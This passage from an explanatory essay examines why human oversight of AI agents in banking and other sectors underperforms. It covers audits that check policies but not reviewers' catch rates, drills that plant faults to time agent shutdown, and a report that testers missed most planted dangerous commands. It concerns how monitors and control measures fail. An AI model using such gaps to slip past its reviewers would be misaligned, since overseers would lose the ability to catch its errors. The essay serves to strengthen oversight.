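A drill could show whether the delay comes from getting permission or from shutting the agent down. The bank would plant a harmless fault and record how long staff took to do each. If permission took two minutes and the shutdown took an hour, the bank should spend its money on engineering. The idea that permission causes the delay would also look weak if companies that had named one person with full power to stop an agent were no faster than the rest.

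### Documents are easier to audit than reviewers

A consultant can write an oversight policy in a week, and an auditor can confirm in an afternoon that it exists. Measuring what share of errors a reviewer catches involves planting errors and collecting data for months. Most of the laws and frameworks described earlier don't require that measurement, so a company that produces only the policy may pass every inspection.

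Pan wants banks to judge each human checkpoint by whether it catches serious problems, changes what the agent would have done, or only adds delay. He accepts that a bank may need a checkpoint for accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. That is reasonable, but it also helps a bank justify keeping a checkpoint that catches nothing.

Organisations are bad at producing some documents too, which complicates the explanation that documents are easier to produce than working review. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a survey in which half of organisations couldn't produce a complete record of AI access within one business day, and a 2024 review by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5 of 20 federal agencies had comprehensive data on each of their uses of AI. A policy is much easier to write than a list of AI systems, because the list has to match what people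 are really using. A record of approvals is also easy to produce, because software can generate it automatically, and it will be complete and accurate even if the reviewer never read a request.

Measuring reviewers may also be easier than companies assume. ANI reports that McKinsey considers it fairly cheap to evaluate AI agents, because many tests don't need someone to supply the right answers. One bank ran ten evaluations of its customer onboarding process, covering consistency, accuracy, time and cost. It required agents to give the same answer to the same input at least 70% of the time. In the least consistent of the published evaluations McKinsey reviewed, about one run in four gave a different answer.

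The bank could test its controllers in the same way by sending fifty payments to two of them separately. If they disagree on ten, one of them was wrong each time, and the bank learns this without knowing which payments were bad. If they agree on all fifty, they may both be careful or both be approving everything, so the bank would still need to plant some errors.

Trading firms give some support to the idea that companies do what auditors look for. European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems every year under a specified heavy load of messages. If regulators required catch rates for the people who review AI actions and companies still produced only policies, something else would have to explain the lag. It also seems quite likely that small companies that nobody audits neglect to test their reviewers just as often as audited ones do, which would cast doubt on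 the explanation.

### Research that companies don't use

Companies may build poor review processes because they don't know the existing research. Psychologists and engineers were studying people who supervise machines long before AI agents existed. In 1983, Bainbridge described how operators lose practice, and in 2021, Green found that policies still required reviewers to do things the research gave little reason to expect they could do.

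Ignorance of the main findings probably doesn't explain the lag. Bloomberg lists automation bias and wandering attention among the problems executives should expect. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name, and Singapore's framework warns of tired reviewers. But knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, and issuing a warning costs an employer much less than shortening shifts or giving reviewers time to practise without the agent.

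Companies that do use the research may also draw the unwelcome conclusion that they should rely less on human review. Anthropic planted dangerous commands, as a human-factors researcher might, and found that its testers missed most of them. It then made its automated reviewer the default. This was a reasonable response to the result, but it reduced human review without improving it.

Some of the older research may also not carry over. A pilot who monitors an autopilot knows the correct heading, while a police officer who reads a model's analysis often has no such standard to check it against. Relins and Birks argue that nobody yet has the experience to evaluate general-purpose AI properly in police work, because the field has no agreed criteria or methods. Their argument may apply less to agents that make payments, because an account number is either right or wrong.

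To test whether review is poor because companies don't use existing research, a company could give one group of reviewers the recommended breaks, rotation and practice, let a similar group work as usual, and plant the same errors in both groups' work. If both groups missed about the same share of the errors, unused research would not be the reason. Until someone runs such a trial, companies can fairly say that researchers have tested few of these remedies on people who oversee agents.
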